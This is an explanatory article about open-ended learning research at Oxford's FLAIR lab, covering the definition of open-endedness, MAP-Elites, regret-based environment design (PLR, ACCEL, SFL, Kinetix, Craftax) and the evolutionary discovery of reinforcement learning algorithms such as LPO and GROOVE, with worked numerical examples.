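# Open-ended learning and automated scientific discovery at Oxford's FLAIR lab

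## The Oxford lab and the idea of open-ended learning

The Foerster Lab for AI Research (FLAIR) is a machine learning group in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford, led by associate professor Jakob Foerster. The group studies how artificial agents learn alongside one another, how computers can search for better learning algorithms, and how a system can keep producing new problems and discoveries without people supplying each one, which researchers call open-endedness. Lab members first worked on generating training tasks and finding learning algorithms by automated search, and later had language models write such algorithms. In 2024, one of the lab's doctoral students helped create the AI Scientist, a pipeline of language models that carries a machine learning study from idea to finished paper.

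### The lab

FLAIR dates from about the autumn of 2021. According to the University of Oxford's *Jakob Foerster* profile, Foerster joined the department that autumn. Chris Lu, who later helped start the AI Scientist, began his doctorate at the lab in October. Foerster had done his doctorate at Oxford, with periods at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and had then worked at Facebook AI Research in California. In September 2024 he returned part-time to the company, by then called Meta.

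The lab's exact size is unclear. Foerster spoke of running "a big lab" in an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Deep RL and the future of AI*. jobRxiv's *BOLD Fellow* advert gives a figure of more than 80 researchers, but this covers the whole British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), which brought FLAIR together with four other groups in 2026.

Foerster became known for his work on multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn at once and each keeps changing the problem the others face. His interest in open-endedness grew out of that work. In 2023 he told Robin Chauhan, host of the TalkRL podcast, that the automatic design of training environments is a multi-agent problem, with a teacher that sets tasks and a student that learns from them. Environment design is also relevant to the practical problem of getting agents trained in simulation to cope with the real world.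 He expected almost a majority of the lab's future papers to involve environment design or open-endedness.

As a further reason, he argued in the same conversation that training on human text can bring a model roughly to human level on many tasks, but he could imagine that going far beyond that level would require systems that train on data they generate themselves. Foerster lists the same problem first among his research interests, asking what to do when human data run out but computers keep getting faster.

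### Some machine learning terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a program feeds it an input, compares the output with the desired result, and expresses the error as a single number, called the loss. The program then uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss. It shifts every weight slightly in that direction and repeats the cycle, often millions of times.

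A language model is a large neural network trained on text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Because the training text includes program code and research papers, the same procedure can produce both.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent without giving it correct answers to copy. The agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. It tries things out in an environment, such as a maze or a video game, and receives a numerical reward that measures how well it is doing. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn observations into actions, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The word "agent" is now also used more loosely for a language model that can run code or search the web and then decide what to do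 next based on the results. The AI Scientist relies on language models used in this way.

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. The inner process trains an agent using a learning rule. The outer process measures how well the trained agent performs, changes the rule, and restarts the inner process. The rule improves over many rounds, and researchers can then try it on tasks that weren't used to develop it.

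Such searches take a lot of computing, since judging one candidate rule may mean training an agent from scratch. FLAIR could run them largely because of a change in software. Reinforcement learning programs used to simulate the environment on a computer's central processor while the neural network ran on a graphics processor (GPU), and data had to move between the two. JAX, a programming framework, lets researchers write both parts for the GPU. Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that this made experiments at academic scale around 1,000 times faster, so researchers could use a few GPUs to answer questions that once needed a data centre.

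### A formal definition of open-endedness

People often describe an open-ended system as one that endlessly produces new and interesting things. Both adjectives are imprecise. A machine that prints random digits keeps producing new sequences, but few people would call them discoveries. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter account. The eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, not at FLAIR, though three of them (Michael Dennis, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel) had written a 2021 paper on environment design with Foerster.

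Their account involves a system and an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, one at each time step, which could be game strategies, aircraft designs or scientific papers. The observer uses the sequence to train a statistical model that predicts later artifacts. Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing only the first t artifacts, and E is the average over the system's randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

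The first is novelty. Freeze the observer's knowledge at any time t and choose any later artifact T. Somewhere beyond T there must be another artifact, T′, that the observer would find harder still to predict:

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

The second is learnability. Now hold the artifact fixed and let the observer see more of the history before predicting it. The error must fall:

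for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an observer who has seen 10 artifacts has an expected error of 2 on the 20th and 3 on the 50th. Novelty requires this kind of increase in error for later artifacts. If the observer's expected error on the 20th falls to 1.5 after seeing 15 artifacts, that is the kind of decrease learnability requires.

Random noise fails. Imagine a television that shows one of ten patterns at each moment, all equally likely. An observer soon works out that each pattern has a one-in-ten chance, and after that no future frame is any harder to predict than the next one, so novelty is gone. Hughes and colleagues then vary the example: someone with a remote control keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, each with its own random distribution. Now there may be surprises at every switch, but past channels carry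 no information about the next, and it is learnability that fails. (The noisy television is a stock problem in research on curiosity, where an agent that seeks out surprise may sit in front of the screen for ever. As it happens, Chris Lu built the version that appears in several well-known papers on the subject.)

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as open-ended. The artifacts are the successive policies that AlphaGo produced during training. They are novel because they contain winning moves that human professionals would have thought improbable, and learnable because people who study those moves do better against the program. Further training still produces policies that beat those people. AlphaGo plays only Go, so a system can be open-ended and still very narrow.

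Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world. To a human observer, its growing range of skills is open-ended at first, but the novelty eventually levels off because the richness of the tasks and the size of the network are limited. They call AdA finitely open-ended, with a time horizon of about one month of training.

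Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, incomprehensible to a mouse and nothing new to a superintelligent alien. The observer's choice of error measure determines which features of an artifact are worth predicting, so the definition has no separate term for what is interesting. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix this measure in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent better ones, and credit the system with them.

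Read literally, the conditions are very demanding. Learnability requires every additional artifact to improve the prediction of every later one, so a single uninformative artifact would disqualify a system. The argument that AlphaGo is open-ended relies on games and win rates rather than computed values of ℓ. The definition is perhaps most useful as a prompt to ask whether a supposedly open-ended system still surprises an informed observer and whether studying its past output helps predict later output.

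### Archives and quality-diversity search

The definition leaves open how to build such a system. One answer came from evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that improves designs by repeated variation and selection. Researchers in artificial life were already discussing open-ended evolution in the early 1990s. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which removes the goal from the search. Their standard illustration is a robot in a maze. A program that favours robots that end up closest to the exit can get stuck in a dead end separated from the exit only by a wall. Novelty search favours robots that end up somewhere earlier robots did not, and it can find the way out as a by-product of exploring. To determine what counts as new, the program must keep a record, called the archive, of what it has already found.

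Pure novelty has a drawback, since plenty of new things are no good. Quality-diversity methods bring performance back in, but only among candidates of the same kind. The best-known is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune described in 2015. It divides the possible designs into a grid and keeps the best example found so far in each cell. Take an imaginary search for walking robots, sorted by weight and number of legs, with each cell showing the speed of the current best in metres per second:

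| | Two legs | Four legs | Six legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.9 | 1.1 | empty |
| Heavy | 0.5 | 0.8 | empty |

At each step, the program takes a robot from the grid, changes it at random and tests the result. Suppose the first offspring is light, has four legs and walks at 1.3. It replaces the robot in its cell, which walks at 1.1. The next offspring is heavy, has six legs and walks at 0.4. It is slower than every other robot in the table, so a search for speed alone would discard it. MAP-Elites keeps it because its cell was empty. A few steps later, a lighter variant of it might walk at 1.9 and become the fastest of all. The archive thus preserves stepping stones, designs that prove useful only through their later variants.

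A grid like this cannot be open-ended for long by the standard of Hughes and colleagues. It has six cells, a person chose the two axes, and once the cells are full the search can only improve on kinds of robot already there. Making the space larger brings back the earlier problem of telling interesting novelties from the endless pointless ones. Hughes and colleagues see language models as a way to address this problem. Because these models are trained on a vast amount of human writing, they capture some of what people find interesting, and they can also produce variations on an existing example. An evolutionary search can therefore use them both to propose changes and to select which results to keep.

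The AI Scientist applies this principle to research ideas instead of robots. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing archive of ideas from which a language model proposes further ones. It cites Mouret and Clune's paper and a 2017 essay on open-endedness by Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros as forerunners.

### The people who link the lab to the AI Scientist

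Clune, now at the University of British Columbia, is also a senior author of the AI Scientist, which therefore shares an author with MAP-Elites as well as drawing on its ideas. The main link to Oxford is Chris Lu. While a doctoral student at FLAIR, Lu started an internship in May 2024 at Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo. The first AI Scientist paper came out that August, and in October Lu left for a full-time job at OpenAI. The 2026 *Nature* article lists Lu under both Sakana AI and FLAIR. Its statement of contributions credits Lu with the original idea and structure of the system, the first working version, and the lead on the 2024 version that starts from human-written code. Cong Lu, a different person, worked at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia and shares credit for starting the project and for its original ideas.

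Foerster's part was smaller. The 2024 paper lists him as one of three equal advisers, with Clune and David Ha of Sakana AI. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues state that he "provided advice, feedback and writing", while they credit Ha and Clune with overall guidance of the project. Of the eight authors, only Foerster and Chris Lu list FLAIR as an affiliation, so calling the AI Scientist a FLAIR system would overstate the lab's role. Its connection to the project is mostly through Lu, a student who had spent the preceding years there working on the automated discovery of learning algorithms.

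## 2021 to 2025: generating training tasks for reinforcement learning agents

Reinforcement learning agents often fail in environments only slightly different from the ones they trained in, as Jiang, Dennis and colleagues noted in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). For example, an agent that trains in a single maze can succeed by memorising the turns. It may then fail if one wall is moved, because its training never rewarded a more general skill.

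One remedy is to vary the tasks. In domain randomisation, people decide which features of the environment can change, such as the number and position of walls, and a program draws each training task, called a level, at random. The agent learns little from many of these levels because some are trivial and others have no solution. Searching for the levels where the agent scores worst doesn't solve the problem, because the goal may be walled off there.

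Environment design (in full, unsupervised environment design) gives the choice of levels to a "teacher" program that adapts to the agent, or "student". Michael Dennis and colleagues set out the framework in 2020 and proposed that the teacher should look for high regret:

regret = V(π\*) − V(π)

Here V is the average total reward on a given level, π is the student's policy and π\* is the best possible policy for that level. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, a student that gets there in 30% of attempts has a regret of 0.7. Regret is 0 when the goal is walled off, because even the best policy scores 0, and when the student has mastered the level. A teacher that selects levels with high regret therefore avoids both impossible and mastered levels.

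The approach also has some theoretical support. At a Nash equilibrium, neither the teacher nor the student can do better by changing only its own strategy. The student then has a minimax regret policy, meaning that its largest regret on any level is as small as possible. If a single policy can solve every solvable level, the student's policy at equilibrium will do so. Jiang and colleagues caution that their theorems describe the equilibrium and don't guarantee that training will reach it.

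### Replaying difficult levels

In the first method of this kind, PAIRED, the teacher itself learned to build levels by reinforcement learning, which was slow. Jiang and colleagues got better results by generating levels at random and choosing carefully among them. Foerster was a co-author, though the paper lists him at Facebook AI Research and not at Oxford. Their algorithm, a version of Prioritized Level Replay (PLR), repeats the following steps:

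1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
2. For a new level, let the student attempt it without learning from the attempt, and estimate the regret. If the estimate is high enough, put the level in a buffer of limited size.
3. For a replay, pick a level from the buffer, favouring those with high estimates. Train the student on it and update the estimate.

As the student improves, its regret on old levels falls and harder ones take their places.

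The algorithm doesn't train the student on new random levels, even though the student could learn from them. Original PLR did train on them, and Jiang and colleagues proved that this weakens the guarantee. Let r be the share of episodes that are replays, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward. At equilibrium, the worst-case regret of original PLR can exceed the best achievable value by up to 2B(1 − r). If total reward ranges from 0 to 1 and half the episodes are replays, this comes to 1, which is no guarantee because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. Training only on replayed levels removes this gap.

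They tested this on a car-racing game. The student agents trained for 5 million steps on random tracks, then drove on 20 copies of Formula 1 circuits, which the track generator could not have produced. The version that trained only on replays did significantly better than original PLR, with half as many network updates. It also beat the best earlier agent for the game, with less than 0.25% of the training steps.

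### Why regret has to be estimated

To calculate true regret, the teacher would need the best possible policy for every level, but finding those policies is the purpose of training. PLR therefore estimates regret from the student's record. Both common estimates use the student's value function, a network that learns to predict future reward.

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares those predictions with the best total reward the student has ever obtained on the level, R_max. It averages the difference over the T steps of an episode, where V(o_t) is the prediction from what the student observes at step t:

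MaxMC = (1/T) Σ_t [R_max − V(o_t)]

Positive value loss (PVL) instead looks for pleasant surprises. The prediction error at step t is δ_t = R_t + γV(o_{t+1}) − V(o_t), where R_t is the reward received and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. A positive error means that the step turned out better than predicted. PVL adds up the errors from each step onwards, replaces negative totals with zero and averages the results:

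PVL = (1/T) Σ_t max(Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k, 0)

The number λ controls how quickly the weight of later errors fades.

These estimates can fail in simple cases. If the student always solves a level for a reward of 1 but its value function keeps predicting 0.6, MaxMC gives 0.4, while the true regret is 0. If the student has never solved a solvable level, R_max is 0, so the score is about 0 or lower, while the true regret is 1. Jiang and colleagues knew that PVL was biased because it depends on the student's current policy, but they found that both estimates worked well in practice.

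### ACCEL: editing levels

Random search becomes less effective as more features can vary, because useful levels become rarer. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), again including Foerster, addressed this in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*. Their algorithm, ACCEL, adds an editing step to PLR. After the student trains on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random changes to it, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal. The student attempts the edited level without learning from it, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high. ACCEL relies on similar levels having similar regret, so that small edits to a useful level often produce another useful one.

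In the maze experiments, ACCEL started with empty rooms, and the levels gained more walls and longer solution paths during training. After about 350 million steps, the students were tested on much larger mazes of 51 by 51 tiles. Students trained with ACCEL solved 53%, compared with 25% for PLR, and those trained with the other methods failed. Successful students roughly followed the left-hand wall, which works in mazes of any size and helps explain how they solved the larger ones.

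A second test used a two-legged walker on terrain with eight adjustable features. ACCEL reached almost 75% of the best possible performance, nearly three times PLR's result. In a separate experiment with five features, ACCEL solved 12% of the hardest terrains, compared with 1% for PLR.

This terrain came from POET, a 2019 system by Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley that evolves terrains along with a population of specialised walkers. ACCEL trains a single generalist agent on one desktop GPU. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that it produced terrains of similar difficulty with a small fraction of POET's training steps, which they give as under 0.05% in one place and under 0.5% in another. ACCEL's agent had low success rates on six of POET's extremely difficult terrains.

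Some of ACCEL's advantage comes from starting with easy levels, and this mattered more for the walker than for the mazes. In 2026, researchers were still studying how much the later curriculum contributes, and *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* compared PLR, ACCEL and other methods on four-legged robots.

### Running everything on the graphics processor

These experiments used simple environments such as mazes and walkers, partly because richer ones were too slow at this scale. To speed up simulation, the lab used JAX to run it on the GPU along with the training. PureJaxRL, Chris Lu's set of reinforcement learning programs, compiles the whole training loop to run on the GPU, with thousands of copies of the environment in parallel.

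In *Craftax*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) used JAX to rewrite Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Their version ran up to about 250 times faster than the Python original. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, could train on it for 1 billion steps in 51 minutes on one GPU and reach about 90% of the maximum reward. A person making five moves a second would need more than six years of continuous play to complete 1 billion steps.

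Researchers need many such runs because results vary with the random starting point. Matthews and colleagues compared five algorithms on their harder game, also called Craftax, with ten runs each. At about an hour a run, the comparison takes roughly two days on one GPU. Craftax runs 169 times faster than the original Crafter, so the same comparison would take nearly a year at Crafter's speed. These savings put large searches within a university's budget. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes one such search, which used PLR to choose the tasks for discovering a learning algorithm.

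### Craftax: a harder test

Craftax combines Crafter with elements of the dungeon game NetHack. The player descends through nine randomly generated floors and has to find food, make tools and fight 19 kinds of creature. The effects of potions change in every game, so an agent has to discover them each time. There are 65 achievements, and harder ones earn more reward. One author, who knew the rules thoroughly, needed about five hours of play to complete them all in one game for the first time.

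The learning algorithms tested by Matthews and colleagues mastered most of the basic achievements but made no progress on the harder ones. Extra rewards for exploring didn't help, and ten times more training helped only slightly. Results have improved slowly since then. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) report that the best agent earned 18% of the maximum reward. *CODE-SHARP* (2026) reports that, as far as its authors knew, no algorithm trained on the game had got past the fourth floor.

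Environment design also did poorly on Craftax. Only original PLR clearly beat training on random levels. The version that trains only on replays, which the theory favours, did only slightly better than random levels, and one form of ACCEL did worse. Matthews and colleagues suggest that these results are partly due to nearly all Craftax levels being solvable, which leaves few bad ones to filter out. The replay-only version also makes fewer updates in the same number of steps.

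One kind of ACCEL edit also had the apparent side effect of making levels easier. With it, agents collected diamonds in more than 30% of games on replayed levels, but in only 7% on ordinary ones. This is an example of a general problem that *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) describes. The training data keep shifting because the curriculum determines what the student experiences and the student's behaviour shapes the next curriculum.

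### "No Regrets" and the p(1 − p) score

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) questioned the regret estimates in *No Regrets*. All six authors, including Foerster, were at Oxford. They used a simulated robot that steers towards a goal using a laser rangefinder. For the best student trained by PLR with MaxMC, they collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%. They then ran the student on these levels again and compared each regret estimate with the student's success rate.

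MaxMC showed no correlation with how much the student could still learn from a level, and it rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was weakly related to how much the student could still learn, but it was so noisy that it was also high for levels the student had already mastered. The students were therefore spending much of their training on tasks they could already do. Rutherford and colleagues think the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings is bad at predicting its future reward. These measurements are better evidence that the scores fail to track learning than that they are strongly linked to success, which is the claim the paper's abstract emphasises.

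As a replacement, they adopted a score that Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues had proposed in 2023. The score, called learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the student solves the level. The table compares learnability with true regret on a solvable level, where success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0.

| Share solved, p | True regret, 1 − p | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
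|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0 the student never succeeds, so it gets no example to learn from, and the score is 0 × 1 = 0. At p = 1 it has nothing left to learn, and the score is 1 × 0 = 0. The score is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Rutherford and colleagues interpret p as the chance of a useful success and 1 − p as the room for improvement, so the product p(1 − p) roughly measures expected progress. It is also the variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Tzannetos and colleagues had shown that, in two simple settings, choosing the task with the highest score maximizes expected improvement at each step.

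With its default settings, the resulting method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), tries the student on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability scores. It then trains the student for 50 rounds, with half the levels in each round from this set and half newly generated at random, before making a new selection. The extra trials would take a long time on a slow simulator, but they run quickly in JAX.

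To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels and compared the methods on the levels where each did worst. SFL was the most robust across the environments they tested, although in the single-robot task every method had a similar average over all levels. A version using true regret, which they could calculate for this task by allowing only solvable levels, did as well as SFL. That suggests maximising regret is sound but the estimates of it are flawed. When they allowed impossible levels, the same score (1 − p) did badly because it favoured them.

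SFL needs tasks with a clear success or failure and no randomness in how the environment responds. Other researchers have adopted its score for such tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to select levels and cites the Oxford findings as the reason.

### Kinetix: millions of physics tasks

Craftax is one game with many maps. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a two-dimensional physical world of circles, polygons, joints and thrusters, designed to produce tasks that differ in kind. In every task, the agent controls the motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. Depending on how the parts fit together, this could mean walking, grasping an object or playing pinball.

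The physics engine, Jax2D, runs the same instructions for every scene, so one GPU can simulate thousands of different machines at once. It was 4 times faster than Box2D, the standard engine it imitates, and 30 times faster when the comparison included training an agent.

A program generated tens of millions of random tasks and discarded those that were solved even when the agent did nothing. SFL then selected which of the rest to train on. In early trials, PLR and ACCEL had done no better than random selection. After 5 billion steps of training, Matthews and colleagues tested the agents on 74 human-designed levels, in three sizes, that the agents had never seen. Agents solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones at the first attempt, but progress on the large ones was slow and uneven. Larger random scenes were probably more often impossible to solve, so fewer of them were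 useful for training.

The agent did better when it could practise. With a limited amount of extra training on each large level, a pre-trained agent generally learned faster than one starting from nothing, though on at least one level it was slower. In the most striking case, a car has to drive away from its goal to gain enough speed to jump a gap. An agent trained only on this task never reached the goal in 1 billion steps. The pre-trained agent reached it about 5% of the time without practice, and reliably after a little more training. Matthews and colleagues saw this on only 2 of the 74 levels.

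More variety may also make it harder for agents to keep learning as their tasks change. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reached this conclusion, though it found that variety helped agents transfer what they had learned. One of its tests trained a single agent on ten sets of Kinetix levels in succession.

### From games to mathematics problems

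In 2025 the lab extended Craftax to several players. In one version, a forager, a miner and a warrior have to trade food and materials to survive. Training four agents for 250 million steps took 57 minutes on one GPU. Al Omari and colleagues tested groups of agents with their main algorithm in the version without fixed roles, and every group earned less than 15% of the maximum reward.

In January 2026, *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues) applied environment design to language models. Four of the six authors were at FLAIR. Each level is a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. The program keeps an archive of problems sorted by setting, as in MAP-Elites, and the student rewrites them. The student can change the setting, add irrelevant sentences, or alter the mathematics and work out a new answer. For example, a problem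 about how long a fog bank takes to cover a city was altered so that the fog slows down as it advances.

The program has the model attempt each new problem several times and estimates p(1 − p) from the results. A garbled problem usually gets no correct answers, so it scores 0 and stays out of the archive. A wrong stored answer is harder to detect if the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer. The program regularly returns clean original problems to the archive to stop errors from building up. Röpke and colleagues found that training with rewritten problems improved the model's mathematics substantially more than ordinary reinforcement learning or selecting among existing problems did.

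### People still define the task space

All these systems choose tasks from a space that people defined in advance. ACCEL can rearrange a maze, but it can't turn the maze into a different game. Kinetix has a much wider range, but its designers chose the parts, the single goal and the program that generates the scenes. DéjàQ starts from human-written problem templates and uses a hand-written list of settings. By Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, an informed observer could eventually stop being surprised by any of them.

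The choice of task space also limits what the agents can do outside it. Jiang and colleagues warned in 2021 that their methods can't be expected to prepare an agent for a setting that the adjustable features don't cover, and that choosing those features well is difficult. The successful transfers in this work were from one simulated task to another. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that billions of practice steps would be impractical in the real world. In *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026), Li, Tio and Varakantham make a similar objection to methods that assume an unlimited supply of random levels.

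*OMNI-EPIC* widens the range of possible training tasks by having a language model write tasks and their environments as program code. It uses a model of what people find interesting to guide the choice among tasks.

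## 2022 to 2025: finding learning algorithms by evolutionary search

Environment design changes an agent's tasks but not its learning algorithm. From 2022, Chris Lu and others at the lab also searched for better learning algorithms. Foerster explained in his interview with Cashin-Garbutt that existing reinforcement learning algorithms need engineering work for every new problem, and that the lab wanted ones that learn from less experience and work off the shelf.

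### The two loops and evolution strategies

The search is a form of meta-learning: an inner loop trains a new agent with a candidate algorithm, and an outer loop changes the algorithm according to the agent's reward. Let φ stand for the numbers that define the algorithm, such as the weights of a small neural network. The outer loop tries to maximise

F(φ) = the expected total reward of an agent after K updates with algorithm φ

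One approach, meta-gradients, uses calculus to trace how a small change in φ would alter each update and therefore the final reward. Storing every step takes too much memory, so researchers usually trace only a few updates at a time. This favours algorithms that raise reward quickly over ones whose benefits appear later.

Evolution strategies avoid the problem. The program adds random noise to φ, trains an agent with each noisy version, and moves φ towards the versions that did well. It estimates the best direction as

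(1/(nσ)) Σ_i F(φ + σε_i) ε_i

where n is the number of versions, ε_i is the noise in version i and σ sets its scale. Researchers often draw the noise in opposite pairs, +ε and −ε, to make the estimate less erratic.

Take an invented algorithm with two weights, φ = (0.5, 2.0), and σ = 0.1. Four versions give these results:

| Noise ε | Weights tried | Trained agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.6, 1.9) | 60 |
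| (−1, 1) | (0.4, 2.1) | 50 |
| (1, 1) | (0.6, 2.1) | 58 |
| (−1, −1) | (0.4, 1.9) | 52 |

Multiplying each reward by its noise and summing the products gives 60 − 50 + 58 − 52 = 16 for the first weight and −60 + 50 + 58 − 52 = −4 for the second. Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives (40, −10), so the first weight should go up and the second slightly down. With a step size of 0.001, φ becomes (0.54, 1.99), and the next round starts from these values.

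Every row of the table requires a full training run, so the method depends on fast simulation. All the versions run the same program with different numbers, so a GPU can train many agents in parallel.

### Discovered Policy Optimisation

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022), Lu, Kuba and colleagues used evolution strategies to improve on PPO, the standard algorithm from the Craftax experiments. PPO uses two numbers for each action in a batch of the agent's experience. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that situation. The ratio, r, is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Training raises r where A is positive and lowers it where A is negative. A large change based on one batch can ruin a policy, so PPO removes the incentive to move r outside a narrow band around 1.

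Earlier in 2022, Jakub Kuba, Christian Schroeder de Witt and Foerster had shown that PPO belongs to an infinite family of algorithms, which they named Mirror Learning. Each algorithm in the family chooses the new policy that maximises the average of

rA − f(r, A)

Here f, the drift function, penalizes large changes to the policy. It must never be negative, and it must be zero and flat at r = 1, where the policy hasn't changed. In theory, any f that meets these conditions produces a policy that never gets worse from one update to the next and ends up optimal. This guarantee assumes that each update finds an exact maximum, which neural network training only approximates.

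PPO's penalty is f = max(0, (r − clip(r))A), where clip(r) is the value inside the band closest to r. If the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2 and an action has A = 2 and r = 1.5, then rA is 3 and the penalty is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which leaves 2.4. At r = 1.2 the penalty is zero and rA is also 2.4, so raising r past 1.2 gains nothing.

Lu and colleagues replaced f with a network that has one hidden layer of 128 units and just over a thousand weights, and they kept the rest of PPO. The network's eight inputs combine A with 1 − r and log r so that all are zero at r = 1. The network has no constant terms, so its output is zero there too. A final step keeps the penalty flat at r = 1 and never negative. They also added PPO's own penalty to the network's output, so the search began close to PPO. If PPO had been optimal, the network could have learned to add nothing.

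They evolved the network on a single task, Ant, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The search tested 32 candidates in each of 672 rounds, for a total of about 21,500 training runs of 30 million steps each, and took two days on four GPUs. The resulting algorithm, Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), beat PPO on most of the other simulated robots in tests with ten runs each, even though it used settings chosen for PPO. PPO was the only outside algorithm in the comparison, so the paper's description of LPO as "state-of-the-art" claims more than the tests show. Lu and colleagues caution that the method could overfit to details of the PPO code they built on.

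The starting point mattered a great deal. In a separate experiment, the researchers evolved a penalty from scratch on several robots, using 350 specialised AI chips for two days. The resulting penalty did much worse than LPO, though it reproduced PPO's cut-off for actions with a negative advantage.

### Reading a formula out of the network

To find out what LPO had learned, Lu and colleagues plotted how strongly it pushes r up or down for different values of r and A. They picked out the two features that appeared most consistently and wrote a formula that reproduces them:

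- for A ≥ 0, f = max(0, x − 2 tanh(x/2)), where x = (r − 1)A
- for A < 0, f = max(0, x − 0.6 tanh(x/0.6)), where x = A log r

tanh(x) is close to x when x is near zero and levels off at 1 when x is large, so the penalty is tiny near r = 1 and grows as r moves away from 1. The next table shows the push on r (the slope of rA − f) for some example values, again with a PPO band from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage A | Ratio r | Push under PPO | Push under the formula |
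|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.28 |
| −1 | 0.9 | −1 | −0.97 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 |

The first two rows show what Lu and colleagues call cautious optimism. PPO stops encouraging a good action at the edge of the band, while the formula keeps encouraging it, but less strongly as the change and the advantage grow. It is wary of very high advantages because they may just be estimation errors. The last row shows "rollback", where the formula makes a bad action more likely again once it has become much rarer, so the agent keeps trying it occasionally. Agents trained on Ant with LPO or the formula spread their choices more evenly across actions than agents trained with PPO.

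The formula takes two lines of code and performed as well as LPO. The plots also had spikes near r = 1, but adding them to the formula didn't help, so Lu and colleagues left them out as probable artefacts. The discovery was only partly automatic, since people chose the family of algorithms, interpreted the plots and wrote the formula.

### GROOVE: choosing tasks for a learning algorithm

LPO replaces one term of PPO. Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which Junhyuk Oh and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves much more of the update rule to a neural network, including what the agent learns to predict about the future. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* examined how the choice of training tasks affects such a rule. The training tasks were gridworlds, small grids with walls and objects that carry rewards, and the tests used MinAtar, a set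 of simplified Atari games. LPG did better on MinAtar after training on five hand-designed levels than after training on 64 random ones.

The paper's method, GROOVE, chooses the levels automatically with Prioritized Level Replay. It needs a different measure of regret because it trains a learning algorithm rather than an agent. On each level, GROOVE trains one agent with the learned rule and another with A2C, a hand-designed algorithm. The regret is the A2C agent's final reward minus the other agent's, so it is high on levels where the learned rule still does worse than A2C.

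Exact regret against the best possible policy, which is computable for gridworlds, worked less well as a guide. The paper suggests that this measure favours artificially difficult levels because it does not account for training time. Positive value loss, a common estimate of regret in environment design, did worse than random selection on three of the four MinAtar games.

After training only on gridworlds, GROOVE scored higher than LPG on 39 Atari games, lower on 17 and the same on one. Both remained below the best hand-designed algorithms. Training GROOVE took three hours on one GPU, whereas the original LPG code took 24 hours on a 16-core TPU, a specialised AI chip. The lab's next study found a weakness in meta-gradients, which GROOVE used in its outer loop.

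### Taking the remaining training time into account

LPG and LPO apply the same rule throughout training, regardless of how much training remains. In *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave both an extra input, n/N, the share of training steps already used. LPG also received log N because its training tasks varied in length.

When candidate algorithms are tested on different tasks, one may score well just because its task was easy. Jackson and colleagues therefore tested both candidates in each +ε and −ε pair on the same random task and recorded only which did better.

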